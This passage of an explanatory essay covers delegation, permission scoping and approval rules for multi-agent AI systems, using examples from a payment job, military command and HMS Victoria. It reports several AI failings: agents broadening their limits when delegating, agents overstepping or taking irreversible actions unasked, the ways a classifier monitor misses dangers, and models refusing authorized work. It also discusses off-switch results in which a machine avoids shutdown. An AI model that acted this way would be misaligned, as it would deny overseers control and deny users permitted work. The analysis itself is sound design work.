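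Neither the constitution's passage on orchestrators nor the 2025 scope rules specify how a worker can verify a secondhand approval or whom it should tell if the orchestrator is the problem. The test of a legitimate business reason is better at catching malice than honest mistakes. A mistaken instruction to delete old logs could pass, for example, because plenty of legitimate businesses delete them. Honest mistakes are a concern because Shekkizhar and colleagues found that agents often drop or broaden their principals' limits when they delegate.

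In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect misunderstandings to spread more easily in longer chains. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. If the zone is wide and each agent forwards whatever isn't clearly forbidden, a small misunderstanding at the top can reach the bottom unchallenged. They want agents to recognize when an apparently safe request is ambiguous enough to question, but their paper proposes a framework and doesn't test whether agents can do this well.

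Tomašev and colleagues also discuss the authority gradient, a term from aviation for differences in rank, experience or ability large enough to discourage people from speaking up. A worker may have a similar problem because its training inclines it to agree and follow instructions. Yet they recommend a steeper gradient for irreversible tasks, where a worker's objection could be most valuable. A designer can resolve this by treating the right to act and the right to object separately. For example, the refunds worker can be unable to delete the log but completely free to question an order to delete it.

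A worker can also treat instructions that loosen its limits differently from those that tighten them. Askell and colleagues advise more caution about unlocking behavior than about restricting it. If the orchestrator tells the refunds worker to stop using the test system, the worker can comply. If it tells the worker to use the live system, the software should require a recorded approval from someone authorized to give it.

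### A budget, a file area and an expiry time

An orchestrator can't safely pass on its whole authority, because each worker needs only part of it and several full copies can add up to more than the user allowed. A well-designed grant of authority has a scope that covers only named actions and resources. It can also set conditions, such as allowing trial charges only after the refund tests pass. A depth limit caps how many more layers of agents may receive authority under the grant.

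In the payment job, suppose the shop owner gives the orchestrator $100 for computing and trial charges. The orchestrator keeps $25 and gives $25 to the refunds worker, $20 each to the checkout and subscriptions workers, and $10 to the worker that tests the finished shop. The refunds worker then starts a currency worker to handle refunds in other currencies.

| Limit | Orchestrator | Refunds worker | Currency worker |
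| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Budget | $100 | $25 of the $100 | $5 of the $25 |
| Files it may edit | All payment code | The refund folder | One file in the refund folder |
| Expiry | 6 p.m. | 4 p.m. | 3 p.m. |
| Trial charges | On the vendor's test system | On the test system, once the refund tests pass | None |
| Further layers of workers | Two | One | None |

Whenever an agent passes on part of its budget, the software should check that

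own spending + budgets given to workers ≤ own budget.

It should subtract the currency worker's $5 from the refunds worker's balance before the currency worker starts, leaving $20. If it waited until the money was spent, the refunds worker could start several workers against the same balance. If the currency worker uses only $3, the remaining $2 can go back to the refunds worker.

File areas don't need dividing in the same way, since two workers can read the same folder without using it up. Each worker's area only has to lie inside the area of the agent that started it. If the currency worker finds a rounding error in a file shared by all the payment code, the refunds worker can't give it permission to edit that file, because the refunds worker doesn't have that permission either. The orchestrator does have it, and can also consider how the edit would affect checkout and subscriptions. If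 the error is in the tax code, which is outside the orchestrator's area, only the owner can approve the change.

Each expiry time gives the agent one level up at least an hour to check and use the result. If the refunds worker tries to let the currency worker run until 5 p.m., the software should change the expiry time to 4 p.m. or earlier. Expiry times also cut off forgotten workers, which would otherwise keep their access after the job ended.

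Suppose the owner stops the job. If the agents have to pass the message down, and each one does so promptly 95% of the time, it will get through the orchestrator and the refunds worker to the currency worker promptly only about 90% of the time. It would be safer for the software to check every action against the owner's original grant, and to cancel that grant when the owner stops the job. The currency worker would then lose its authority at once, even if the refunds worker had crashed. The currency worker might still be partway through an action, so it needs a safe way to undo or finish that step.

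How much authority to remove at each level depends on the task. Besides reversibility, Tomašev and colleagues consider how easily someone can check the result and how much sensitive background the worker needs. The orchestrator doesn't have to trust the currency worker very much, because the worker's calculations are easy to check against known answers and don't require customer names. A worker investigating a customer's complaint might need private records and reach a conclusion that is hard to check, which is a reason to narrow its other powers.

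### How inherited permissions undo a restriction

A worker's settings can look restrictive but have no effect. A designer might set up a reviewer that may only read files, while the user has allowed the main session to edit anything. Whether the reviewer can edit files then depends on how the software combines the two settings. The opposite conflict arises if a user makes the session read-only and then starts a fixer whose settings allow it to edit refund files.

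| How the software combines the settings | Read-only reviewer in a session that may edit | Fixer with editing rights in a read-only session |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The session's setting wins | Can edit any file | Can only read |
| The worker's setting wins | Can only read | Can edit refund files |
| Both settings must allow an action | Can only read | Can only read |

Requiring both the session's setting and the worker's setting to allow an action is the only rule that preserves every restriction. If the session's setting overrides the worker's, the reviewer gains powers its designer meant to withhold, and the reverse lets the fixer exceed the user's limit. Codex workers inherit the user's restrictions, which guards against exceeding that limit, but a designer still needs to check that a worker's own tighter restrictions still apply.

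Tools can also provide a way around a limit. A reviewer without a file editor may still be able to change files from the command line, and one allowed to start other workers could start a fixer. If the reviewer runs on the owner's computer with the owner's saved passwords, it may be able to enter the vendor's live system without any special tool. OpenAI's 2026 rule against getting around restrictions through delegation covers some of these cases, but it is a stated limit, not an enforced one. Designers should also test enforced limits by telling each worker, in a harmless copy of the system, to try something forbidden. For example, they could tell the reviewer to change a dummy file to check that its access is read-only.

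### Boundaries and rules of engagement

Armies give subordinates freedom within limits known as control measures. One such measure is a boundary, a line on a map that separates the areas of neighboring units. A commander can usually maneuver freely within the unit's own area but must coordinate with the neighboring unit before moving or firing across the boundary. Boundaries make mission command easier because units that stay apart need less permission for each move.

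A worker's file area has much the same purpose, but blocking a change doesn't help the worker coordinate with anyone. The refunds worker may have good reason to change a file that belongs to checkout, so its brief should name the agent that can approve the change or make it for the worker.

Rules of engagement set out when and how military units may use force. In US practice, a subordinate commander can make them stricter but can't loosen them without approval from above, so authority shrinks as it passes down, as in the payment example. One important exception is a unit's right to defend itself, which US rules preserve and a subordinate commander can't simply take away. Workers also need a few powers that no orchestrator can remove, such as the ability to stop safely and report a problem, though they don't need a right of self-defense.

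Most military limits are stated limits, which soldiers are physically able to break. A soldier can fire across a boundary without the neighboring unit's agreement, so armies depend on training, discipline and the threat of punishment. Designers of AI systems can make many forbidden actions impossible, which is useful because punishing a worker agent after it has finished would achieve little.

### Who answers for the result

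US Army doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but still holds them responsible for what their subordinates do with it. Tomašev and colleagues likewise consider delegation to include assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Calling the orchestrator accountable for its workers may be a useful way to organize the checks, but an AI agent can't compensate a customer or lose its job, so a person or company still has to answer for any harm.

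In the payment job, the shop answers to its customers for a wrong refund, even if the error began two levels below the orchestrator. Whoever configured the agents should answer to the shop for the limits they chose, and the software supplier should answer for whether those limits worked. Askell and colleagues note that operators who accept Anthropic's usage policies take responsibility for appropriate use of Claude on their platforms. Contracts and the law may divide legal liability differently, so the owner should find out who is liable before the agents start work.

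To work out who is responsible for a mistake, the owner needs a record that links each action to the grant that allowed it, the agent that issued the grant and the human who approved the original scope. Suppose the currency worker changes a file and customers receive the wrong amounts. If the file was outside the worker's area, the software failed to enforce the limit. If it was inside, the owner can use the record to find which agent gave the worker access, then check whether that agent's brief included the rounding rule.

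## Choosing when a worker must ask first

Some actions within a worker's grant of authority are still risky enough that the orchestrator should have a say before they happen. For example, the refunds worker may have access to a test database that all the workers share, and if it rebuilds that database at the wrong moment, it wipes out the other workers' test data. A designer can give each kind of action one of four rules.

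| Rule | What the worker does | If nobody answers | Example in the payment job |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Approval first | Proposes the action and waits | The action doesn't happen | Rebuild the shared test database |
| Veto window | Announces the action and goes ahead after a set time unless someone stops it | The action happens | Install a package that all the payment code will load |
| Act and report | Acts, then tells the orchestrator at once | The action has already happened | Add a newly found failure code to the shared payments document |
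| Act freely | Acts and gives details only if asked | Nobody needs to answer | Restructure the refund function |

The rules correspond to part of a scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Their ten levels of automation range from the human doing everything to the computer ignoring the human. In the usual short version, the computer needs the human's approval at level 5, gives the human a limited time to veto at level 6, and acts and then informs the human at level 7. At level 8 it informs the human only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to.

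### Command by negation

Navies have long used the veto window, which the US Navy calls command by negation. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in an Australian Army journal, traces it to the Second World War and the decade after. Radar gave commanders more information than they could absorb, aircraft and guided weapons left them less time, and no commander could stay alert around the clock. Commanders therefore authorized warfare officers to decide in their presence, and intervened only to change or veto a decision.

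Navies use this method mainly for defensive or routine actions that they have planned in advance, because an incoming missile leaves no time for discussion. The commander keeps the decision to fire a long-range strike missile. Other permissions vary with the threat, the ship's readiness and whether the commander is in the operations room. For instance, an officer can give an authorized reply to another warship's challenge without asking, but may have to tell the commander immediately afterwards, which amounts to "act and report".

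Command by negation depends on a commander who is listening and who understands the situation in much the same way as the officer. An orchestrator that sees only final reports isn't listening, so a worker that announces an action and waits for a veto is acting freely after a short delay. For a veto window to work, software has to show the orchestrator each announcement and confirm that the orchestrator has read it before the time runs out.

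### A threshold for asking

A worker should ask for approval when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *a*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is a mistake, *L* is the loss if it is, *c* is the chance that the superior catches the mistake, and *a* is the cost of asking, including the delay. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, the orchestrator would catch 70% of such mistakes, and a question costs $10. Asking prevents an expected loss of $70, so the worker should ask. If the worker could undo the mistake for $100, asking would prevent an expected loss of only $1.40, and the worker should act. With these chances, asking starts to pay when the possible loss exceeds about $714.

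Asking also risks having the orchestrator block a good action. If it refuses 1% of sound proposals and each refusal wastes $500 of work, every question costs about $5 more. That hardly matters for the $5,000 risk, but it means many smaller risks aren't worth asking about.

The chance of a mistake is the hardest number to estimate. A worker that has never heard of the accounting software will think a change to the error messages is safe. So the designer should estimate *p* for each kind of action from the records of past jobs, and allow for the uncertainty in a short record. Fifty changes without a mistake are still consistent with an error rate of almost 6%. If a mistake could lose $300, the worker should act without asking at an error rate of 2%, but ask first at 6%.

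### Forty workers and one orchestrator

Asking causes longer delays when many workers share one superior. Suppose an orchestrator directs 40 workers, and each asks a question every ten minutes. Four questions arrive each minute, but if the orchestrator needs 20 seconds for each, it can answer only three, so the queue grows by one question a minute. After an hour, 60 questions are waiting, and a new one will take 20 minutes to reach the front.

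This assumes workers carry on with other tasks while they wait. If each worker stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow forever, because a waiting worker asks no new questions. But the orchestrator still answers only three questions a minute, so about ten of the 40 workers are idle at any moment and the job takes a third longer.

A higher threshold fixes the problem. Suppose half of the questions would each prevent an expected loss of $10 to $25, and the rest would prevent more. If workers ask only when the expected loss is above $25, two questions arrive each minute. With random arrivals, a question waits an average of about 20 seconds before the orchestrator turns to it. Workers still ask about the $5,000 risk, and each question they skip loses at most $15, which is the $25 it could have saved minus the $10 cost of asking.

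The orchestrator needs most of the spare time this creates, because at 2.9 questions a minute, just below its capacity, the average wait would be almost five minutes. Software can prevent such long waits by raising the threshold for asking as the queue lengthens, though it should exempt irreversible actions. The orchestrator can also receive fewer questions by recording answers that concern several workers in their shared document.

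### Why frequent approval fails

Too many questions can also make the answers worse, at least when humans give them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the agent's requests to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most commands are safe, so high approval rates don't prove carelessness, but an experiment in the 2026 post suggests that many users stop reading the requests. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

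The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users, who have more to lose. Even so, catch rates this low would change the decision about the $5,000 risk. With a 13.6% chance of catching the mistake, asking prevents an expected loss of $13.60, barely more than the question costs. At 5%, it prevents an expected loss of only $5, so asking isn't worth it.

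Users consider larger questions more carefully. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its requests for permission. Some of them probably changed their minds about what they wanted rather than spotting a dangerous plan, but the rejections show that people read plans. A designer who can ask for only a few human approvals should reserve them for plans and for actions that are hard to undo.

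Experienced users seem to shift from approving an agent's actions in advance toward vetoing them. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, as summarized by jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rose from 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users step in when something looks unusual. According to the study's text, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), part of the shift may come from people changing a default setting. Part may also arise because people who dislike the product leave before their 750th session.

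Anthropic's auto mode replaces most human approvals with a second model, the classifier. Reading files and editing the project's own code need no check. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as running most commands or launching a worker. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions went on. On a harder set of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the human.

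The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because these might lead it to a bad decision. It did worse when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and the results of the agent's tools. An orchestrator that has just read a worker's persuasive report may therefore judge that worker's request poorly, and a separate approver could do better.

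The orchestrator's instructions appear in a worker's context where a user's message would, so any task looks as if the user had authorized it. Claude Code therefore checks a task when the orchestrator hands it over, because the classifier can still compare it with what the user said. Claude Code also reviews the worker's actions before the results go back to the orchestrator.

### Do agents know when to ask?

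Workers can't apply a threshold unless they notice that they face a risky choice, and tests suggest that they often don't. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removed or muddled three to five essential facts in each of a set of coding and database tasks. Agents could get the facts by asking a simulated human the right questions. With all the facts supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models. On the coding tasks, no model solved much more than 10%.

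The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59%, but almost two-thirds of its questions were irrelevant. Trinh and colleagues score agents on both missed gaps and irrelevant questions, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything.

Many gaps became visible only after the work began. When Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions from the task description alone, it found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks, compared with 61% when it could explore. A backbrief therefore can't replace questions during the job.

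*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask about the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% right. Models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it required only a report. On one task, seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted one another. Designers therefore shouldn't count on a worker to slow down before an irreversible step, and software should require approval for the irreversible steps it can recognize.

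Agents are also better at judging when to ask than at stopping to ask while they work. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models a proposed action and had them choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission 47.5% of the time. When it had to carry out the same tasks itself, it stopped to ask the user 4.2% of the time. All ten models asked less often when acting. This second test didn't show the proposed action or mention permission, and Pochampally can't say which difference caused the drop.

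Explicit rules work much better. When a written policy determined the right answer, the three models Pochampally tested were correct 97% to 100% of the time. These were simple cases, but they suggest a brief should include "ask before rebuilding the test database" instead of "ask if unsure". The designer can work out the threshold in advance and give the worker a list of actions that need approval.

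The wording of a worker's question also affects whether it acts on the answer. When models asked a simple permission question and received a fixed reply of yes, they then acted 97.5% of the time. When they asked for permission and information together, they acted only 75% of the time, because the same reply didn't supply the missing fact. A worker should ask for permission and for facts separately.

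Training may also help a worker ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model to do this, and it then solved more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on.

### What to do when nobody answers

A worker that asks first also needs a plan for when no one answers. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system that ten members of a California research group used heavily from June to December 2000. Each user had a software agent, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give presentations.

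In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to let the user decide, and then waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues sat in meeting rooms while an absent user's agent waited. The researchers added a five-minute time limit, after which Friday decided itself. One agent then canceled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its rules didn't account for the inconvenience to everyone else.

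The time limit had turned approval first into a veto window, and no one had considered which decisions could safely go ahead unanswered. Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with planned sequences of actions. For example, Friday could ask its user, postpone the meeting to gain time, ask again and only then decide. It chose a sequence by weighing the likely quality of each party's decision, the chance of a reply, and the harm done by keeping others waiting or postponing the meeting. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once had a value of 14.8 in their model, compared with 41.9 for asking first and deciding if no reply came, and −277 for asking and waiting forever.

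The new version handled most or all of the trial's nearly 700 meetings, depending on when the switch took place, and never repeated those serious mistakes. Because the users included the people who built the system and there was no comparison group, the trial is better evidence of how such rules fail than of how much the new ones helped. Some users started arriving a minute or two early in case their agents decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

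The refunds worker can likewise ask to rebuild the shared test database, work on the error messages while it waits, and ask again if no one answers. If there is still no reply, it should leave the database alone and report that part of the job as unfinished, because not getting an answer doesn't make the rebuild any safer.

### The always/never dilemma

For some actions, doing nothing is dangerous too. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls the nuclear version of this problem the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off without that order. Measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. A lock that needs a code from headquarters helps prevent unauthorized use, but if an attack destroys headquarters, the lock could also prevent an authorized response. Giving field commanders authority in advance helps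 ensure they can respond after such an attack, but can make unauthorized use more likely.

From the early 1960s, the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with coded locks. The navy's missile submarines, however, had no such locks for most of the Cold War, because their crews might lose contact with headquarters. The navy relied instead on procedures that required several people to act together.

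Designers of AI systems can often avoid the dilemma by requiring approval for the dangerous action but not for the protective one. If the refunds worker finds that its trial charges are reaching real customers, it should be able to stop them at once, even if the orchestrator has crashed, but it should need approval to restart them. The dilemma remains when stopping is itself harmful, such as halfway through a database change.

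### When deferring to a superior pays

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask why a machine would let a human stop it. In their model, a robot is trying to serve a human but is unsure whether an action is worth anything to that human. It can act, switch itself off or propose the action and let the human decide. If *U* is the action's value to the human, and the human always decides correctly, the robot's gain from proposing is

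*E*[max(*U*, 0)] − max(*E*[*U*], 0),

where *E* means the expected value. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth $100 to the shop owner and a 40% chance of costing $100. Acting at once is worth $20 on average. Asking an owner who always decides correctly is worth $60, because the owner stops every harmful action. If the owner is right only 80% of the time, asking is worth $40. If the owner is right less than 60% of the time, acting at once is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

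The robot's willingness to defer therefore depends on its own uncertainty and on the human's judgment. A worker that is sure it understands the purpose has little reason to ask, which is dangerous if it is wrong. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when the machine knows things the human doesn't, the best joint strategy sometimes has it avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the machine defer less. This is a reason to put the power to stop a worker in software the worker can't control, instead of relying on its incentives.

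*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns what a human values from the orders it receives. The paper proves that, if the robot has a correct model of the human, always obeying is the best policy only if the human never gives a mistaken order. If the human does make mistakes, a robot that sometimes disobeys can do better.

That result depends on the robot's model being right. If the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot disobeys too often, and if it includes considerations that don't matter, the robot obeys more. Suppose the owner orders the refunds worker to keep an awkward error message. A worker that considers only clarity and correct refunds will think the order is a mistake. If it also considers that other software might read the message, it has a reason to comply. Milli and colleagues conclude that, for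 now, machines should err on the side of obedience. Language models don't calculate values this way, but a worker with a short brief is especially likely to be missing something its superior cares about.

### Refusing a bad order

Sometimes a worker can see that following an order would defeat the order's purpose. The term "intelligent disobedience" comes from guide dogs, which learn to refuse a command to walk into traffic. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) describes five steps for a machine facing such an order. The machine keeps track of its standing goals, works out what the person wants now, infers how the person plans to get it, and checks that plan against both sets of goals. In the fifth step, if the plan conflicts with those goals, it can suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the order.

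Suppose the orchestrator tells the refunds worker to convert all the test records to a new format, and the worker discovers that the only backup is damaged. The immediate goal is to convert the records, and the standing goal is to keep them usable. The orchestrator evidently plans to restore the backup if anything goes wrong. That plan can't work, so the worker should propose making a new backup first. This keeps the orchestrator's goal and changes only the steps.

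Refusing to act is usually much safer than acting against orders. One of Mirsky's examples is a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to remove explosives from a fire. If a worker could override its limits whenever it judged the reason good enough, those limits would not be reliable, so a designer should let workers refuse orders but not override their limits. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) models a human leader and a machine that can override unsafe orders. It draws on other research for the idea that a machine must be able to understand and follow instructions before it can selectively disobey them. Refusals can also be mistaken. Pochampally cites a 2026 test in which models often refused authorized actions that only looked risky.

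*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine that refuses must give considered reasons, and that people should be able to overrule it in at least some situations. In the payment job, the worker should send the orchestrator its refusal, the evidence about the backup, and its proposed alternative. If the orchestrator insists, software should send both sides of the disagreement to the shop owner and hold the conversion until the owner decides.

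## What goes wrong when workers have too little discretion

A worker can object to a bad order only if it can tell the order is bad, and the objection helps only if someone has time to consider it. Tight control often removes both conditions. Suppose the orchestrator gives the refunds worker a conversion list without explaining its purpose and requires approval for any departure from it. The worker will finish quickly and its code will match the checkout worker's if the list is right. But if the list is wrong or out of date, the job can fail in five ways, each of which leaves signs in the run log, the record of every message, tool call and result.

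| Mechanism | What happens in the payment job | Signs in the run log |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Delay | The worker waits for an answer while other workers change the shared code | Long gaps after questions; answers that refer to an old version of a file |
| Overload at the top | The orchestrator handles so many reports and requests that it loses track of the job | It reassigns finished work, picks the wrong worker or declares the job done too early |
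| Local knowledge lost on the way up | The worker finds a scheduled job that calls the old library, but leaves it out of the report | A fact appears in the worker's log and in no later message |
| Exact execution of a wrong plan | The worker uses the replacement on the list, although some refunds then fail | The worker notes a mismatch and carries on; every step succeeds but the result is wrong |
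| Learned passivity | The worker stops suggesting changes | Questions and objections dwindle, even when the brief invites them |

### The first day of the Somme

On 1 July 1916, the British and French attacked German lines near the river Somme. The British suffered 57,470 casualties that day, including more than 19,000 dead, and most of their attacks in the north failed. But at the southern end of the British front, the 30th Division entered the village of Montauban just after 10 a.m. and took the trench beyond it within about an hour. Hundreds of German troops retreated across the next valley. The Germans had so few reserves nearby that they sent cooks and clerks to help hold their second position. Patrols found Bernafay Wood, the next objective, nearly empty, and the French division on the right was ready to advance again.

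The 30th Division stayed where it was. The plan allowed it to push east only if the attack farther west captured Fricourt, and that attack had not done so. The division's orders also stressed preparing for a counterattack. Two days later it occupied Bernafay Wood with only six casualties. By the time it attacked Trônes Wood, just beyond, the Germans had brought up more troops, and the division lost 2,300 men there and nearby in about a week.

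The historian Martin van Creveld blames the rigid plan at the Somme for wasting the success at Montauban (*Command in War*, chapter "The Timetable War"). Military History Online's *'Lions Led by Donkeys'* judges the plan by the standards of mission command and finds flawed assumptions as well as rigid control.

Other facts complicate this lesson. Slow information can't fully explain the halt, because by 11:15 a.m. an aircraft crew had spotted British troops on the far side of Montauban and drawn a sketch for the infantry's headquarters. The timetable had also helped the infantry capture the village, because the artillery moved its fire forward at fixed times and the infantry followed close behind it. The historians Robin Prior and Trevor Wilson put much more weight on artillery than on infantry tactics in explaining where the British succeeded and failed that day.

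It is also not certain that going on would have worked. The neighboring British division did not catch up until the afternoon, and the Germans counterattacked before dawn the next day. The counterattack failed against troops who had spent the night digging in, but it might have done better against a division scattered through the woods.

High Wood, a few miles away, is a clearer case of delay. It lay undefended for most of 14 July while British corps headquarters with overlapping responsibilities issued orders and counter-orders. The British did not capture it until 15 September.

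An orchestrator can repeat the mistake at Montauban by telling the refunds worker to start its second phase only after the subscriptions worker has finished. The wait makes sense if the second phase relies on the subscriptions worker's payment records. Otherwise, if the subscriptions worker gets stuck, it holds up the refunds worker for no benefit. The brief should give the reason for the wait, so that the refunds worker can point out when it no longer applies.

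Delay can affect AI agents as easily as armies, because it doesn't depend on human psychology. It is often less dangerous for agents, since a worker's own copy of the code stays the same while the worker waits. But that copy goes out of date as other workers merge their changes, and live systems and websites keep changing in the meantime.

### How often the orchestrator is at fault

Overload has the most direct evidence from AI systems. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one system each for writing research reports, writing code, browsing the web and answering questions by combining sources. In each system, a GPT-4o orchestrator directed two to four workers, which ran on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Annotators blamed each failure either on the orchestrator, for bad planning or choosing the wrong worker, or on a worker, for misusing a tool.

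On average, orchestrators caused 67.7% of the failures and workers caused 32.3%. The orchestrator's share was highest (79.0%) in the system that combined sources, where it often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Its share was still 63.8% in web browsing, where workers did worst because of broken image links and unexpected pages. Some orchestrators noticed that a worker had gone wrong and changed the plan, but then lost track of the task and either repeated steps or stopped too early.

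These shares probably make orchestrators look worse than they are. Zhu and colleagues point out that an orchestrator can often make up for a worker's mistake, but only by doing more reasoning itself, so a failure that starts with a worker may look like the orchestrator's fault. Their two categories also don't clearly cover a worker that uses its tools correctly but leaves an important fact out of its report. And they didn't test giving workers more freedom, so we can't conclude from the 67.7% that it would have helped. When Kim and colleagues removed the orchestrator, more tasks failed.

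In a larger experiment, Zhu and colleagues had orchestrators running on many different models direct seven workers through 679 tasks. They measured how unsure an orchestrator was about which worker to use next by its entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that it chooses worker *i*. Entropy is 0 when the orchestrator is certain. It is about 0.7 when one worker has a 90% chance and the others share the rest equally, and 2.8 when all seven are equally likely. Zhu and colleagues then described how entropy changes over the steps *t* of a task with the curve

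*H*(*t*) = *A*e^(−*γt*) sin(*ωt* + *φ*) + *β* ln(*t* + 1) + *H*₀.

The sine term represents the search for a plan, which swings between options and then settles. The logarithmic term represents the growing uncertainty as reports pile up in the orchestrator's context. The size of that effect, *β*, was 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.37 for DeepSeek-V3.1, so by this measure accumulated reports increased DeepSeek's uncertainty more.

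The curve's good fit to the data is weak evidence for the explanation, because a curve with six adjustable numbers can match almost any pattern over six steps. A direct test is more convincing. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the workers' reports with clean, correct ones, *β* fell from 0.47 to 0.16 and *A*, the size of the initial swings, fell from 3.16 to 0.49. When they added noise to the reports, *A* rose to 9.85. Overload therefore depends on the quality of workers' reports as well as their quantity. That is a reason to let a worker retry a failed search or settle a contradiction between two documents itself, instead of passing every problem to the orchestrator.

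More reasoning by the orchestrator didn't solve the problem. With GPT-5 as the orchestrator, 25.1% of steps succeeded at the high reasoning setting and 30.2% at the low one, which used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues call this the "Reasoning Trap" and suggest that a model's own reasoning crowds out its instructions and the workers' reports. GPT-5 was also one of the best at detecting and recovering from workers' errors, scoring 92.7 out of 100. But it completed only 12% of the tasks, so handling errors well was evidently not enough to keep a long task on course.

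All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the best completed 44% of the tasks, so current orchestrators probably do better. But any model has a finite context window, and a large enough job will fill it. Cursor ran into a similar limit when it made one integrator merge the work of hundreds of agents.

### Why workers can't correct the orchestrator

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a guide for organizations that use AI agents, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) reason that an orchestrator's limits constrain the whole system. If it divides the job badly or picks the wrong specialist, the mistake affects every worker below it, and the workers generally can't see enough of the task to notice. Detailed instructions make this worse, because a worker that only follows a list seems to need no background.

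Knowledge also gets lost as reports move up. If each report passes on 90% of the facts that matter, about 73% remain after three layers of reporting. This can happen even when workers are honest, because each has to guess what the agent above it will find important. The refunds worker might mention the scheduled job if it knew that customers relied on it, but a conversion list gives it no reason to think they do.

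AI systems have an advantage over armies here. A company commander's impressions of a battlefield are mostly in the commander's head, but a worker's log contains the files it read and the results it received. An orchestrator with access to the log can search it for a missing fact if it suspects that something is missing. A required field in the worker's report for anything unexpected would help the orchestrator recognize when to search.

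### The order that sank HMS Victoria

On 22 June 1893, Britain's Mediterranean Fleet was steaming off Tripoli, in what is now Lebanon, in two parallel columns 1,200 yards apart. Its commander, Vice-Admiral Sir George Tryon, ordered the columns to reverse course by turning toward each other. Each ship's turning circle was about 800 yards across, so the columns needed to be at least 1,600 yards apart. Officers on Tryon's flagship, HMS Victoria, had told him that 1,200 yards was too close, but he insisted on it.

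Rear-Admiral Albert Markham led the other column in HMS Camperdown. He couldn't see how the turn could be safe, so he delayed acknowledging the signal. Tryon asked by semaphore, "What are you waiting for?" Markham then ordered his column to turn, and Camperdown rammed Victoria, which sank in about a quarter of an hour. Tryon and 357 others died.

Markham had written permission to avoid the danger. Just before the fleet sailed, Tryon had circulated a memorandum telling captains that if literal obedience would cause a collision with a friendly ship, they were to avoid the danger and still achieve the purpose of the order if possible. At the court-martial, Markham testified that he had forgotten the memorandum, according to the South Canterbury Times' *The Victoria Court Martial*. Camperdown's captain, Charles Johnstone, knew about it but told the court it had no bearing on such a case. If an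 orchestrator adds "use your judgment if something looks wrong" to a conversion list, the worker may also fail to act on that permission, because the rest of the brief is written as if the worker's job is to comply.

Tryon's habits had also taught his officers to wait. The Spectator's *The New Doctrine of Discipline*, published that July, quotes Markham's testimony that he had hardly known the purpose of many earlier maneuvers until Tryon explained them afterwards. Markham said he felt no anxiety about the turn because he had "the fullest confidence in the Commander-in-Chief". After seeing many puzzling orders turn out well, he assumed this one would too. Passivity can come from trust in a capable superior as well as from fear. As the ships closed, Victoria's own captain asked Tryon three times for permission to reverse the engines, and waited until he had it. After the collision, Tryon signaled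 the other ships' rescue boats to turn back. One captain ignored the signal, and his boats picked up more survivors than any other ship's.

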